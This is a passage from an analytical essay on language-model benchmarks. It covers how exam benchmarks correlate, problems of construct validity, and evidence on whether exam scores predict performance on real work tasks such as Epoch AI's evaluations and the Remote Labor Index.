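All six exam benchmarks, including MMLU, AGIEval and GAOKAO-Bench, fell into one group. Five of them had correlations above 0.7 with one another, but GAOKAO-Bench correlated less strongly with those five. Zan and colleagues concluded that doing well on exams is a recognizable ability of language models. Benchmarks for the same skill don't always correlate this well. Three benchmarks for summarizing text fell into three different groups, and one test of everyday reasoning had correlations of only 0.2 and 0.06 with two others.

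But agreement among exam benchmarks is weak support for the claim that a model understands physics or history. The benchmarks ask similar questions, mostly in the same format, so a model that is good at picking options will do well on all of them. The same past papers may also have reached the training data for several. Above all, a better model tends to be better at everything. If two tests have correlations $a$ and $b$ with overall quality, and nothing else connects them, their correlation with each other is

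$$r = a \times b$$

With $a$ and $b$ at 0.85, $r$ is 0.72. Two tests could therefore clear the 0.7 mark without sharing any specific ability.

To show that physics scores reflect knowledge of physics, a researcher would need two physics tests in different formats to agree more closely with each other than with a history test. Zan and colleagues report that, within MMLU and two Chinese benchmarks, rankings of small models by broad area, such as science or the humanities, were very close to the overall ranking, so a subject score added little to the total. However, the ERNIE-Bot results described earlier, strong in chemistry and weak in English, show that larger models with different training can have real differences between subjects.

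In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to separate a language model's ability from its size. Psychologists often explain correlated test scores by a few hidden abilities. Kearns argues that when researchers apply this method to language models, the main "ability" they find is often the number of parameters. Computer scientists' formulas for predicting scores from size, on the other hand, ignore measurement error. Kearns combined the two approaches in a statistical model where size influences hidden abilities and those abilities influence scores, with some error. On results from a public leaderboard, the combined model fitted better than the psychologists' version and predicted scores on unseen tasks more accurately than the size-based one.

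This is a promising way to test whether "mathematical ability" describes anything about a model beyond its size. However, the tasks came from a collection of reasoning puzzles rather than school exams, and predicting one benchmark from others doesn't show whether any of them predicts useful work.

Benchmark designers seldom check whether their scores reflect the ability they mean to measure. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 35.2% of benchmark papers compared their results with another benchmark of something similar, and 31.2% compared them with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Among the papers that defined what they were measuring, 47.8% used a definition that other researchers dispute. "Reasoning", the most common subject in the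 review's breakdown, is one term whose definition is disputed. The percentages are approximate, since two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

### Do scores predict other work?

For students, College Board compares AP grades with results in later courses. The equivalent for models would be to compare exam scores with performance on real tasks. Epoch AI has come close to this, but it starts from its Capabilities Index instead of an exam. The index combines many benchmarks to put models on a single scale, even after they score near the maximum on individual tests.

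In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on the broad index. Top marks on a chemistry exam, which is a narrower test, are therefore unlikely to show that a model could do a chemist's job.

In an earlier round, in October, Hong and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each averaged 65% on the work tasks. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead on the index at the time. That round had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design and planning research, and each model made one attempt without help. Averages over so few tasks are imprecise. If the difference between two models typically varied by 25 points from task to task, the average difference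 over 11 tasks would have a standard error of

$$\frac{25}{\sqrt{11}} \approx 7.5 \text{ points}$$

A tie could then hide a true difference of up to about 15 points in either direction.

An index can also hide differences between models when their strengths offset each other. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on the index's mathematics scale but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Someone choosing a model for one of those skills would learn little from the combined score.

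A score of 65% on Epoch's tasks means that the work met 65% of the requirements on a checklist. It isn't comparable to 65% on an exam, which might be a pass. Hong and colleagues point out that someone would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a human had handed it in. The points may also have come from the easier requirements. In October, for example, models suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments. They did better on coding and data analysis, which have clearer goals. Exam questions usually have clear goals too, which may be one reason exam scores overstate how useful a model would be at more open-ended work.

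Epoch's averages also exclude a basic charting task. The team removed it because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one attempt, and the staff now partly automate that step. If evaluators drop every task that models master, the average for the remaining tasks will understate how much of the job models can do.

A model can lead across many kinds of real work and still be a poor choice for one of them, which no single score could show. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks. They chose fields where they expected the strongest models to matter most, such as chip design, law and biology. However, they thought the model was bad at software engineering.

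High exam scores can coexist with low success rates on paid freelance projects. In November 2025, GPT-5 got full marks on Korea's CSAT mathematics paper. The Remote Labor Index, launched a month earlier by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, tests whether AI can complete online freelance projects from start to finish. The initial success rate was 2.5%, and Import AI (2026) reports that it had risen to 16.1% by July 2026. An exam on which a model already had full marks could not have measured that improvement.

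These comparisons show that high exam scores don't guarantee success at work, but the two could still be related. GPT-3.5 would surely do worse than Fable 5.2 on both. Measuring the link would take many models, exams on which their scores still differ, and enough tasks from the same subject to give each model a reliable work score. Six models are too few, because the rank correlation between their exam and work scores would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant by the usual standard.
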